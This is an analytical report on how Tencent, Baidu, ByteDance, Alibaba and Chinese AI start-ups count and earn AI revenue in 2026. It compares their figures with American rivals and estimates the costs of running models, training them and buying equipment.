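AI's effect on games is even harder to isolate. Games revenue rose 11% to RMB47.6 billion in China and fell 9% to RMB18.9 billion abroad. Tencent credits the growth in China to particular titles, including *Delta Force* and *Honor of Kings*. It mostly discloses usage figures for AI. In *腾讯游戏第三季度收入665亿元、国际游戏收入同比下滑9%*, 张 (2026) reports that the AI companion in *Honor of Kings* has a daily usage rate of 80%, and that an AI tutor in a related strategy game reaches 95% of new players. AI commentary from a player's point of view increased the time people spent watching esports by 24.8%.

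These features may well keep people playing for longer, which would give them more chances to buy something, but those purchases would still count as games revenue. AI could also make games cheaper to develop, which would raise profit without adding revenue. Tencent's management says AI can't yet handle the whole development process.

The largest effect may come from Weixin. Lau said in November that AI could add 10% or 20% to Weixin's revenue, which he put at several hundred billion yuan a year, and that the effect should be clear within six to twelve months. If Weixin's annual revenue is RMB300 billion (a guess), the gain would be RMB30 billion to RMB60 billion, more than the RMB27.2 billion a year that ByteDance claims for its large models. This is still only a hope, as Xiaowei had 30 million daily users in November, equal to about 2% of Weixin's monthly users.

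Some of that income might be easier to identify. Lau suggested charging merchants a fee when Xiaowei deals with their AI agents, for example to order a meal. Tencent could report these fees separately, though it has not said it will.

### From keeping chips to renting them out

Tencent used to keep most of its AI chips for itself. In November 2025, Lau said that a chip shortage was limiting the growth of its cloud business but that Tencent had enough chips for internal use, TMTPOST reported. Management was still reluctant to rent out chips in August 2026, when it told investors that Tencent could make more than 30% by reselling computing power it had paid for a few months earlier but would not do so.

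Using computing power in its own business can make sense for Tencent, even though it makes AI revenue look small. Suppose Tencent pays RMB100 million for computing power. If it resells that power for RMB130 million, it makes RMB30 million and its cloud revenue rises by RMB130 million. If it uses the power to improve its advertising and sells RMB150 million more ads, it makes RMB50 million but has no new AI revenue to report.

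By November 2026 the policy had changed. Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng, said the company had assigned more computing power to MaaS and to renting out AI chips, or GPUs. Lau said part of its new capacity would go to paying external customers. Mitchell gave one likely reason, that Tencent could get dramatically more tokens from the same chips than it could a few months earlier. 卫夕指北 suggests another, that investors were anxious to see a return on Tencent's AI spending.

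Cloud revenue growth rose from 21% in the June quarter to 35% in the September quarter. Between the two quarters, MaaS revenue more than tripled and WorkBuddy's grew more than fivefold. 卫夕指北 writes that GPU rental grew by over 30% from the previous quarter, but 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI* (2026) gives the same rate as growth from a year earlier. The quarterly figure is more likely, because a business growing at about 30% a year could hardly have raised overall cloud growth to 35%.

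Tencent didn't publish cloud revenue in yuan, but its other figures give a rough upper limit. Revenue from fintech and business services rose RMB5.5 billion from a year earlier. If cloud revenue grew 35% and accounted for the whole increase, it rose from RMB15.7 billion to RMB21.1 billion. The true amount is probably lower, because consumer loans and wealth management also grew.

The same method gives an upper limit on revenue from MaaS and WorkBuddy. The segment's revenue rose by about RMB3.6 billion from the June quarter to the September quarter. Both products at least tripled their sales, so at least two-thirds of their September-quarter revenue was new. If they accounted for the entire increase, their combined revenue was at most RMB5.4 billion, or RMB21.6 billion a year. It was probably far less, since GPU rental and payment services for businesses also contributed to the increase. The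 limit would be too low only if another part of the segment shrank during the quarter.

Tencent sells its Hunyuan models through a cloud service called TokenHub but does not disclose their revenue. The newest models, Hy4 and Hy4 flash, came out in November, too late to affect results for the September quarter. IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) reports that Hy4 flash processed more than 50 trillion tokens on its first day and costs a twentieth as much per task as Hy4. An analyst asked whether such cheap models would lower the average price of a token. Lau answered that flash models are for winning customers and stronger models are for making money from those customers. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres may delay Tencent's next strong model, although the company expects no immediate effect on its cloud revenue.

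### What Baidu counts as AI revenue

Baidu began reporting AI revenue separately in November 2025, with its results for that year's September quarter. Baidu (2025) called this an "AI-native view" of the business and named three parts:

- AI Cloud Infra is AI infrastructure and platform services for companies and the public sector. It includes GPU cloud, where customers subscribe to AI chips.
- AI Applications are products built on AI or improved by it. The main ones are Wenku, a document library with writing tools, and Drive, an online storage service.
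- AI-native marketing services let advertisers use AI agents and "digital humans", which are computer-generated presenters.

Yicai Global reported the first total as about RMB10 billion in *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*. In February 2026, Baidu (2026) described AI as its "new core", and it now calls the three parts together 核心AI新业务 (roughly "core new AI business") in its Chinese-language results.

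The September-quarter figures below come from 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). The June figures are estimates calculated from the growth rates Baidu published, so they do not add up exactly. The dollar amounts use a rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar, as implied by 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026).

| | June quarter, RMB billion | September quarter, RMB billion | Growth from a year earlier | September quarter annualised |
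|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 7.4 | 8.2 | 94% | RMB32.8 billion ($4.9 billion) |
| AI applications | 2.6 | 2.6 | About 0% | RMB10.4 billion ($1.6 billion) |
| AI-native marketing | 2.6 | 2.4 | -15% | RMB9.6 billion ($1.4 billion) |
| Total | 12.5 | 13.2 | 37% | RMB52.8 billion ($7.9 billion) |

All of the growth came from the cloud business, where revenue rose by about RMB4 billion from a year earlier. That was more than the total increase because marketing revenue fell.

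AI made up 53% of what Baidu calls its general business, which excludes the video service iQiyi. The share was 39% a year earlier and 50% in the June quarter, according to 东方财富网's *百度三季度营收约308亿元* (2026). Part of the year's rise came from a 24% fall in Baidu's traditional business, to RMB9.4 billion. If that business had stayed level, AI's share would have been about 47%.

### Which parts resemble ByteDance's revenue

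AI-native marketing is advertising, unlike ByteDance's large-model revenue. Together with the traditional business, it comes to RMB11.8 billion, almost the same as the RMB11.9 billion Baidu reports for all online marketing. StatementDog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the November 2025 earnings call, gives AI-native marketing's share as 18%, which also matches its share of advertising revenue at the time. A year later the share was about 20%, even though AI-native marketing revenue had fallen, because Baidu's other advertising revenue had fallen faster.

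Baidu blames the fall on competition and on its decision to put user experience ahead of short-term income while it rebuilds search around AI. A search engine that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on an advertisement. AI can therefore reduce advertising revenue as well as increase it, and the accounts don't show that loss separately either.

AI applications are partly comparable, since someone who pays for Wenku to write a report is buying much the same thing as a Doubao subscriber. But Drive mainly stores files, and Baidu still seems to count payments for storage alone as AI revenue. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that the share of Wenku and Drive's daily users who use AI rose 60.7% in a year. Revenue from AI applications was flat over the same period, so the rise in use is a poor guide to what people will pay for AI.

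Qianfan, Baidu's MaaS platform, is the closest match to Volcano Engine, since outside companies buy tokens on both. Baidu reported that revenue from these sales grew 1,159% from a year earlier, to more than twelve times its previous level, but gave no amount, so the business could be tiny or substantial. If Qianfan sold RMB20 million of tokens in the September quarter of 2025, it sold about RMB250 million a year later. If it started from RMB100 million, it reached RMB1.26 billion.

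Baidu's GPU cloud revenue is comparable with ByteDance's $4 billion only if ByteDance's figure includes compute rental. GPU cloud revenue rose 191% from a year earlier and 43% from the June quarter. Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure as a whole grew by about RMB0.8 billion from the June quarter, so unless the rest of that business shrank, GPU cloud earned at most about RMB2.7 billion. That would mean at least about two-thirds of AI cloud infrastructure revenue came from other sources, and Baidu doesn't disclose how much of it came from selling tokens.

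Income from GPU cloud looks steadier than income from token sales. According to a paid feature on Caixin's website, Baidu said that its three largest GPU cloud customers by contract value had all signed multi-year renewals, one of them for six times as long as before. Customers use the chips to train models and to run them for their own users, so Baidu and a customer can both report AI revenue from the same use, as Alibaba and its customers can.

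Baidu may soon earn token income in another way. In November it opened a marketplace where other suppliers can sell access to their models. If Baidu keeps only a commission, even a large volume of sales could add little to its revenue.

### One improvement under three methods

Suppose ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu each offer a furniture shop an AI agent that answers customers' questions inside its advertisements. The shop was spending RMB10 million a quarter on advertising with each company. The agent helps it sell more sofas, so it raises each budget to RMB12 million, including RMB5 million for advertisements with the agent. The agent uses tokens that would cost an outside customer RMB0.3 million.

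| | Extra sales | "AI revenue" | Where the shop's money appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, if it counts only external revenue | RMB2 million | None | Advertising |
| ByteDance, if it also counts internal use | RMB2 million | RMB0.3 million | Advertising |
| Tencent | RMB2 million | No figure published | Marketing services |
| Baidu | RMB2 million | RMB5 million | AI-native marketing and other online marketing |

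All three companies gain RMB2 million, but Baidu's AI revenue is RMB5 million because RMB3 million of the shop's old budget has moved to advertisements with the agent. This assumes that Baidu counts everything an advertiser spends through an agent, which its description suggests but does not state explicitly.

The result would change if the AI worked in the background, choosing better audiences for the shop's ordinary advertisements. Baidu's marketing category covers products such as agents and digital humans, so the extra RMB2 million would probably count toward its traditional business, and Baidu too would report no AI revenue. If the shop instead bought RMB0.3 million of tokens to write its own advertisements, ByteDance and Baidu would both count that amount as AI revenue, while Tencent would include it in its cloud business without reporting it separately.

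### The case for each approach

Reporting revenue lines separately helps investors see whether customers are buying something new. Baidu's results show its cloud growing quickly while its advertising shrinks, which the 1% growth of its general business would hide on its own. Regular reporting also makes it harder to leave out bad news. Baidu's AI-native marketing grew 262% in the first quarter the company reported it and was shrinking a year later. ByteDance has published its large-model figure once, so it can choose whether and when to update it.

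Baidu's method is weak because the company decides what counts as AI. It can add an AI feature to an old product and count all of the product's revenue as AI revenue, even if most customers would have paid anyway. ByteDance's large-model figure seems closer to new sales, but nobody can check that without a breakdown. The figure also probably leaves out any revenue that Douyin, a far larger business, gains from using AI to improve its advertising.

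Tencent's approach avoids an arbitrary split between AI and everything else in products that combine them. A small improvement to a large business can also be worth more than a new product. Tencent's advertising brings in about RMB172 billion a year at the September quarter's pace, so an AI system that raised it by 2% would add RMB3.4 billion, roughly WorkBuddy's annualised revenue. Tencent would not need new customers or a sales force to earn it. If investors judged the company on an AI sales figure, its managers might rent out chips that would earn more if used for advertising.

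Tencent's shareholders cannot check how much AI contributes to its advertising growth, and a company can easily credit AI with growth that came from showing more advertisements. Tencent could address this without reporting AI revenue separately. It could keep a small, random group of users on the older advertising system, compare advertisers' spending per user in that group with spending per user elsewhere, and publish the difference. Internet companies routinely run such tests to decide which changes to keep.

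## Ranking the companies on a common measure

ByteDance has the highest revenue from AI models and applications of any Chinese company, at an annual rate of RMB27.2 billion ($4 billion) in July 2026. Including revenue from renting out AI chips, Alibaba ranks first, at an annual rate of RMB71.7 billion in the September quarter. Ranking the rest requires figures for the start-ups, which sell little besides their models. Those figures go out of date quickly because some start-ups' sales more than tripled over the summer.

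### What the start-ups earn

Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are private, so their figures come from insiders or outside researchers. In 2025, Zhipu's revenue was RMB724 million ($105 million) and MiniMax's was $79 million, according to Fortune (2026). All the later figures are annualised and much larger.

Zhipu earned 73.7% of its revenue in 2025 by installing models on clients' own computers, but that share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026, according to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Most of the growth came from selling access to its models. Annualised revenue from that business rose from $74 million in January to about $1 billion in July, all of it from the API and subscriptions for programmers. According to 虎嗅网, the July figure comes from the Chinese outlet Nandu, which confirmed it with several sources.

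There are two later figures for Zhipu. *Examining China's AI Financing*, published on 17 September by the American research firm Rhodium Group, puts Zhipu at $1.6 billion in August, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives $1.8 billion, which Zhipu had disclosed to investors. Both figures could describe the same month if the larger one covers the whole company, since subtracting 13.5% for installations leaves $1.56 billion, close to Rhodium's figure for model use alone.

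Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $300 million in June, and by September Rhodium put it at $1 billion. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July probably explains much of the increase. Most of the new revenue must have come from API customers, because Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscribers that summer when it ran short of computing power.

In July, The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $400 million to $500 million, about 90% of it from the API. Rhodium's figure of $500 million is probably the same estimate. Rhodium valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annualised revenue, and dividing the reported valuation of $74 billion by 163 gives $454 million, near the middle of The Information's range. Epoch AI, an American research institute, gives about $1 billion for September. DeepSeek's annualised revenue may have doubled in two months, or Epoch may have calculated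 it differently.

Rhodium and Epoch both put MiniMax's annualised revenue at about $800 million. That is hard to reconcile with its accounts, which show actual revenue of only $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). The same article says annualised revenue roughly quadrupled between February and August, which implies about $200 million in February, or $17 million a month. If sales then rose steadily enough to produce the half-year total, they reached about $23 million in June. They would have had to almost triple by August to reach $67 million, the monthly equivalent of $800 million. This is possible, since MiniMax's customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January. But the company may be annualising something broader than revenue, such as advance payments.

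### The comparison

The table uses the latest figure for each company and converts the start-ups' dollar amounts at RMB6.8 to the dollar, the same rate used for ByteDance's RMB27.2 billion. It excludes advertising from Baidu's broad measure to make it closer in scope to Alibaba's.

| Company | Measure | Period in 2026 | RMB billion a year | $ billion a year | What it includes | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
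| *Narrow: models and applications* | | | | | | |
| ByteDance | Large-model business | July | 27.2 | 4.0 | Probably mostly model sales; no breakdown | ByteDance |
| Alibaba | Model and application services | August | Above 16 | 2.4 | Token sales and AI applications | Alibaba, in Statementdog |
| Zhipu | Annualised revenue | August to September | 10.9–12.2 | 1.6–1.8 | API and coding subscriptions; the higher figure may add installations | Rhodium Group; Zhipu |
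| Moonshot | Annualised revenue | August to September | 6.8 | 1.0 | API and Kimi subscriptions | Rhodium Group; Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek | Annualised revenue | July to September | 2.7–6.8 | 0.4–1.0 | Mostly API | The Information; Epoch AI |
| MiniMax | Annualised revenue | August to September | 5.4 | 0.8 | API and consumer apps | Rhodium Group; Epoch AI |
| Kuaishou | Kling revenue | June quarter | 3.4 | 0.5 | Video model only | Kuaishou |
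| *Broad: with compute rental* | | | | | | |
| Alibaba | AI-related product revenue | September quarter | 71.7 | 10.7 | Compute rental, MaaS, applications | Alibaba |
| Baidu | AI cloud infrastructure and applications | September quarter | 43.2 | 6.4 | Compute rental, platforms, document and storage apps | Baidu |
| *Not comparable* | | | | | | |
| Baidu | Core new AI business | September quarter | 52.8 | 7.9 | As above, plus some advertising | Baidu |
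| Tencent | WorkBuddy revenue | Seven days in November | 3.4 | 0.5 | One office assistant | Tencent |

On the narrow measure, ByteDance's lead over Alibaba in July looks secure. Alibaba's model and application revenue was RMB8 billion in May and grew by about 26% a month, which implies roughly RMB12.7 billion in July. ByteDance earned more than twice as much. Alibaba could have been ahead only if more than half of ByteDance's figure came from internal use or other items that Alibaba excludes.

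The order at the end of the year is much less certain. Alibaba's target for December is RMB30 billion, which would exceed ByteDance's July figure, but ByteDance has presumably grown since then. Zhipu, which took in only RMB724 million in all of 2025, is now third, with about three-quarters of Alibaba's August revenue.

ByteDance can't be ranked with certainty on the broad measure because it has not published its income from renting out chips. If its $4 billion includes no such income, it would need about RMB16 billion a year from compute rental to match Baidu and RMB44.5 billion to match Alibaba. ByteDance's Volcano Engine does rent out servers, so ByteDance could rank well above Baidu. To match Alibaba, its rental business would have to bring in much more than all the AI revenue ByteDance counted in July.

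### Did ByteDance earn more than all its rivals combined?

ByteDance did not define the "model companies" whose combined revenue it claimed to exceed. On 1 August, 虎嗅网 added up the revenue of Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and found that ByteDance's was higher than the total.

The table repeats that calculation with newer figures and more companies. The third row uses the estimate of RMB12.7 billion for Alibaba in July and counts MiniMax at only RMB1.6 billion, its average pace for the first half.

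| Rivals counted | Combined, RMB billion a year | Did ByteDance earn more? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba in May, Moonshot in June, Zhipu and DeepSeek in July | 19.5–20.2 | Yes |
| The same four, with Alibaba's August figure | 27.5–28.2 | No, by a little |
| The same four, with Alibaba estimated for July, plus MiniMax | 25.8–26.5 | Yes, by a little |
| Those five, plus Kuaishou's Kling | 29.2–29.9 | No |
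| Alibaba alone, with compute rental, in the June quarter | 49.5 | No |

ByteDance could have made the claim in good faith from the figures that were public on 30 July. But it compared its own July sales with an Alibaba figure from May, and Alibaba's revenue was growing by a quarter each month. The second row instead favors Alibaba, because it includes an extra month of Alibaba's growth.

The estimate for July is fairer, though it still favours ByteDance. It uses Moonshot's revenue from June, before the release of Kimi K3, and MiniMax's average for a half-year in which sales were rising. If the two companies' combined annualised revenue in July was just RMB1.4 billion higher than the table's figure, ByteDance's lead would disappear.

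Leaving out Kling is also hard to justify. Its owner, Kuaishou, is mainly a short-video company, but so is ByteDance. ByteDance's video model, Seedance, probably supplied about half of ByteDance's figure, so the comparison should include Seedance's main rival. With Kling included, ByteDance falls short by at least RMB2 billion, even before counting Tencent's or Baidu's token sales. The claim was therefore probably false for July.

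The claim is safer if "model companies" means only specialist start-ups. In July, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had combined annualized revenue of roughly RMB13 billion to RMB14 billion on these cautious figures, about half of ByteDance's total. By September, their combined annualized revenue was $4.1 billion to $4.6 billion, slightly more than ByteDance's July figure.

Epoch's September estimates for the five other companies, including Alibaba, total $7 billion. ByteDance would have needed to increase its sales by 75% in two months to match that. Its daily token use had been growing by about 16% a month before July, and at that rate its revenue would have reached only $5.4 billion. ByteDance was still easily the largest seller on the narrow measure, but it probably no longer earned more than the others combined.

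### Why two companies can both lead the market

Volcano Engine says it has 49.5% of China's public-cloud MaaS market. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) cites a ranking by the research firm Omdia in which Alibaba Cloud leads China's AI cloud market with 38.1%. Both shares are for 2025, so the period does not explain the difference.

IDC measures Volcano Engine's share by the number of tokens, counting each token equally whatever the customer paid, if anything. Alibaba cites its share from Omdia as evidence of strength in AI agents, models, infrastructure and chip-management software, but its filing does not define the market. Omdia almost certainly measured that market by revenue, because tokens and rented servers cannot be added together as units.

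In 2025, token sales were small compared with infrastructure sales. At Volcano Engine's average price of about RMB1.56 per million tokens, all the tokens in IDC's count would have been worth RMB3.0 billion. Alibaba's AI-related products, which include compute rental, brought in at least RMB4.9 billion in the September quarter of 2025 alone, assuming its external cloud revenue was no lower than in the previous quarter. Volcano Engine could therefore process half of China's tokens and still have a much smaller share of AI cloud revenue than Alibaba.

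Rankings also differ in whether they credit a model's developer or the platform that runs it. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* lists Zhipu's GLM among the outside models on Alibaba's Bailian platform. If a bank buys GLM tokens there, the purchase would count toward Alibaba in a ranking of cloud platforms and toward Zhipu in a ranking of model developers.

Neither share shows who led in July 2026. Both cover a year in which Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue was less than what ByteDance's large-model business reportedly earned in that month alone, and both exclude sales abroad.

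### The American companies earn about ten times as much

The unsourced estimate that EconoTimes reported in November gives $11 billion a year for six Chinese companies and $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. It almost certainly came from Epoch AI, whose figures add up to the same totals. According to 张, who covered Epoch's study in October, Epoch estimates $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Zhipu, about $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. Epoch puts Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at $40 billion.

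EconoTimes says the ByteDance and Alibaba figures include cloud computing, while 张 says they mainly reflect MaaS. 张 must be right about Alibaba, because the $2.4 billion is Alibaba's RMB16 billion for model and application services, and a figure that included compute rental would have been at least $7.3 billion. EconoTimes is therefore weak evidence that ByteDance's $4 billion includes compute rental. But Epoch appears to have taken the $4 billion from ByteDance's announcement, so Epoch's label can't establish what ByteDance counted.

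张 also reports that ByteDance recently raised its 2026 target for MaaS revenue to $4 billion. This may confuse a full-year target with July's annualised revenue, which is also $4 billion. If the target is real, and assuming first-half revenue of RMB6 billion, ByteDance would need to average about RMB3.5 billion a month in the second half, over 50% more than in July.

Rhodium's total is $10.7 billion. *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) describes this as the revenue of all of China's AI models, but 凤凰网 lists only seven developers (Epoch's six plus Kuaishou), which leaves out Tencent and Baidu. The figures also come from different months between March and August, when Zhipu's revenue multiplied. Rhodium's total does little to confirm Epoch's, because both use the same figures for ByteDance and Alibaba, which account for about 60% of the revenue.

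The Chinese total remains far below the American one under any reasonable definition. Adding Kling and Tencent's WorkBuddy to Epoch's estimate raises the Chinese total to about $12 billion, or 11% of the American one. Replacing Alibaba's narrow figure with its latest broad one, $10.7 billion, gives $19.3 billion, or 18%. The 18% figure is too high because Alibaba's compute customers include start-ups whose own revenue is already in the total.

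ByteDance alone earned a tenth as much as OpenAI and a sixteenth as much as Anthropic. In August, 虎嗅网 put ByteDance's revenue at about a sixth of OpenAI's, which it gave as an annualised $25 billion in the middle of the year. OpenAI's figure then rose to $40 billion, while ByteDance's stayed at $4 billion because the company had not updated it. Anthropic may pull further ahead. The New York Times reported in September that it expected Anthropic's annualised revenue to exceed $100 billion by the end of 2026.

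### Why the gap is so large

Chinese companies charge much less than American ones. Most leading Chinese models cost $0.04 to $0.50 per standard task, while Anthropic's most capable Claude models cost about $2 to $4, according to Rhodium's figures in 虎嗅网. Fortune (2026) reports that analysts at OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models and suppliers, found Chinese open models to be 60% to 90% cheaper than leading American ones.

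Depending on where the discount falls in that range, price could explain a small part of the gap or all of it. If Chinese companies sold the same amount at American prices, their revenue would be $27.5 billion instead of $11 billion assuming a 60% discount, or $110 billion assuming a 90% discount. Both calculations overstate the effect of price, because many customers would use less or switch to an American model if the Chinese ones cost as much. OpenAI has also begun competing on price. It cut the API price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% on 30 July, the day ByteDance's figure came out.

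Many Chinese developers also give away their model weights, so other companies can sell the models without paying the developers. Zhipu, for example, released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August and offered the model on OpenRouter at half price. A day later, 12 other suppliers were selling it there. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu.

Zhipu's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model rose by 17% over the same period, so the number of tokens Zhipu processed fell by about 70%.

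The South China Morning Post reports that Epoch found DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models through OpenRouter. 张 applies this share to all spending on DeepSeek's models, but it is hard to believe the share is that low everywhere. If it were, DeepSeek's revenue of $0.5 billion to $1 billion would imply that customers were spending $6 billion to $12.5 billion a year on its models, and the top of that range exceeds Epoch's total for all six Chinese companies. OpenRouter's customers are unusually likely to shop around among suppliers, so model developers probably keep a larger share of spending elsewhere.

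Moonshot is trying to recover some of this money. Under the licence for Kimi K3's weights, companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement with Moonshot. It has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. If the three together earned $1 billion a year from K3, Moonshot would receive up to $300 million, about as much as its annualised revenue in June.

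Enforcing the licence could be difficult. American copyright law usually requires a human author, and a computer produces a model's weights during training, so a court might not protect them. Moonshot would also struggle to find out which companies were using K3 and how much they earned from it. The licence exempts companies that use the model only internally. Similarly, Amazon began offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in October and reportedly shares the revenue with Zhipu.

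Chinese companies' consumer subscriptions also bring in less than American ones, mainly because they are cheaper. A standard plan for MiniMax's video generator costs as little as RMB55 a month and Zhipu's chatbot subscription costs RMB79, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20, or about RMB136. About 7.3% of paying subscribers to Anthropic's Claude are on its top individual tier, which starts at $100 a month, according to the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The share of users who pay is similar, at about 6% for MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025 and about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users that year.

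Even subscriptions to Doubao would not close the gap at Chinese prices. If 5% of its 382 million monthly users paid RMB68 a month, ByteDance would earn RMB15.6 billion a year, or $2.3 billion. That would increase its July figure by more than half, but raise the six companies' combined revenue only from $11 billion to $13.3 billion.

Some of what ByteDance gains from AI appears in its advertising revenue rather than its AI revenue. Producers released about 128,000 short dramas in the first quarter of 2026, more than 95% of them made with AI, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025. An industry insider put peak spending on advertisements for AI dramas on ByteDance's platforms at about RMB120 million a day. ByteDance's whole large-model business earned about RMB75 million a day in July. The advertising figure is a peak, while the large-model figure is an average, and some producers would have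 advertised filmed dramas anyway. Even so, cheap AI video may bring ByteDance more revenue from extra advertising than from Seedance sales.

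## What it costs to earn this revenue

ByteDance has to pay to run its AI models, both for customers and for people who use Doubao free, and to train new ones. It also has to buy chips and data centres, often long before they bring in any revenue. At July's pace, sales probably came close to covering the cost of running the models or slightly exceeded it, but they almost certainly did not cover training and equipment as well.

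### Why every answer costs money

A news site can send the same stored page to millions of readers, but a language model has to compute each answer separately. Each token takes roughly two calculations for every parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 20 billion parameters performs about 20 trillion calculations for a 500-token answer. According to 摩根商研所's *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (2026), an ordinary app can grow from 1 million to 10 million users at almost no extra cost, while a chatbot needs more computing power for every conversation.

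Costs rise with use, but not in the straight line that 虎嗅网 claims. A server handles many requests together, so an extra question at four in the morning costs little more than electricity, while one at the busiest hour may require another server. Better software also lowers costs, and Tencent used it to get far more tokens from the same chips within a few months.

Paying customers add revenue as well as cost. Seedance's reported gross margin of 70% means that about RMB3 of every RMB10 in sales goes on servers and running the model. But ByteDance owns most of its chips, and 高 and 陈 (2026) point out in *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%* that the margin therefore depends on how many years it spreads their purchase price over. Suppose RMB2 of the RMB3 is one year's share of the price of chips that ByteDance expects to last five years. If it expected them to last three, that share would be RMB3.33 and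 the margin would fall to 57%, with no change in what customers pay or receive.

### What free Doubao costs

The same LatePost article, published on 16 June, reported that Doubao uses "tens of millions of yuan" of computing a day. LatePost estimated this figure for May from Volcano Engine's public API prices, the gross margin on Doubao's models and how people use the app, not from ByteDance's accounts. Text chat costs only a few hundredths of a yuan per user per day. Reasoning, reading pictures, and voice and video calls cost several times to tens of times as much.

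They also wrote that Seedance's revenue of more than RMB1 billion a month roughly offset Doubao's computing cost. That implies a cost of about RMB33 million a day, or RMB12 billion a year. With more than 200 million daily users, Doubao costs about RMB0.16 per user per day. But the comparison overstates Seedance's contribution, because at a 70% margin only RMB700 million of each RMB1 billion is left for other costs.

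The estimate could be too high, because it assumes that people use Doubao for 15 to 20 minutes a day, whereas QuestMobile's June figures work out to about nine minutes per daily user. It could also be too low by now, since ByteDance's total token use was rising quickly. It leaves out the data centres that train Doubao's models.

唐辰同学 (2026), in *豆包被迫收费养家，反而拉高了「DAA」的能见度*, says Tan Dai disclosed the same daily cost at Volcano Engine's June conference. The column is poor evidence that ByteDance confirmed the cost, because the number matches LatePost's figure from a week earlier and the column misreports Doubao's 345 million monthly users as daily users.

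A May report by the brokerage Guolian Minsheng Securities gives a much larger estimate of RMB132 million to RMB240 million a day. 唐辰同学 describes this as the cost of one day of free Doubao service on the cheapest Doubao model, but 虎嗅网 describes it as ByteDance's total daily cost, including the free service.

The broader description fits the arithmetic better. The brokerage very probably multiplied ByteDance's whole token count by a list price. ByteDance's models were processing 120 trillion tokens a day in April, and its cheapest model, Seed 2.0 Mini, cost RMB0.2 per million input tokens and RMB2 per million output tokens. At those prices, a day's tokens would come to exactly RMB132 million if half were input and half output (an average of RMB1.1 per million), and exactly RMB240 million if all were output.

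That makes the range a poor measure of what free users cost. It includes tokens that customers pay for, and it treats a selling price as a cost. It also assumes far too much output, since most tokens are input. With 10% output, the same method gives RMB46 million a day. Larger models would raise that amount, but LatePost's figure of tens of millions is still the better estimate for Doubao. 虎嗅网 annualizes the top of the brokerage's range to nearly RMB100 billion and calls it a loss without subtracting any revenue.

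### Training models and buying equipment

A complete training run for Seedance 2.0 cost several hundred million yuan, according to an industry insider who based the estimate on the model's size. Language models cost three to five times as much in total, because developers train more versions, more often and for longer. If a Seedance run costs RMB300 million, a language model would cost RMB0.9 billion to RMB1.5 billion. Failed experiments, data and staff add to that. 高 and 陈 report that the team checking data for ByteDance's models grew from about 1,500 people to more than 3,000 this year, to prepare material for coding models.

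ByteDance has also ruled out saving money by training its models on the outputs of leading American ones. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told an internal meeting in July that the company would not do this even if that left it behind Chinese rivals for a while, 董 reports.

Equipment costs far more than any single training run. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centres, and ByteDance has published no figure for it. Everything known about its 2026 plan comes from unnamed people:

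- In December 2025, the Financial Times reported a plan for RMB160 billion, against about RMB150 billion in 2025. More than half would go on advanced chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).
- On 9 May 2026, the South China Morning Post reported an increase of at least 25%, with a larger share for Chinese chips (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). This is the origin of the "over RMB200 billion" in most later articles.
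- By late June, ByteDance was reportedly discussing as much as $70 billion, or about RMB476 billion. 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, traces this to Bloomberg's sources and adds that spending could reach $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions stay good.

The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* attributes the May increase to rising memory-chip prices as well as larger ambitions, so part of it paid for higher prices rather than extra capacity. Because the $70 billion was still under discussion, RMB200 billion is the safer figure for ByteDance's planned spending.

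July's annualised large-model revenue of RMB27.2 billion is about 14% of the RMB200 billion in purchases for one year. This ratio overstates the cost of earning that revenue, because equipment lasts for years and some of it serves Douyin and TikTok. Spread over five years, the RMB200 billion comes to RMB40 billion a year, which is still more than the revenue and doesn't include purchases made in other years.

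### Did ByteDance's profit collapse?

ByteDance's net profit fell by a single-digit percentage in the first half of 2026, to about $20 billion, even though revenue rose about 30% to $120 billion, according to The Information. If profit fell 5%, ByteDance kept about 23 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 17 cents a year later. At the 2025 rate, it would have earned about $27 billion in the first half of 2026. The Information attributes the fall to AI spending, although TikTok's push into American e-commerce probably cost money too.

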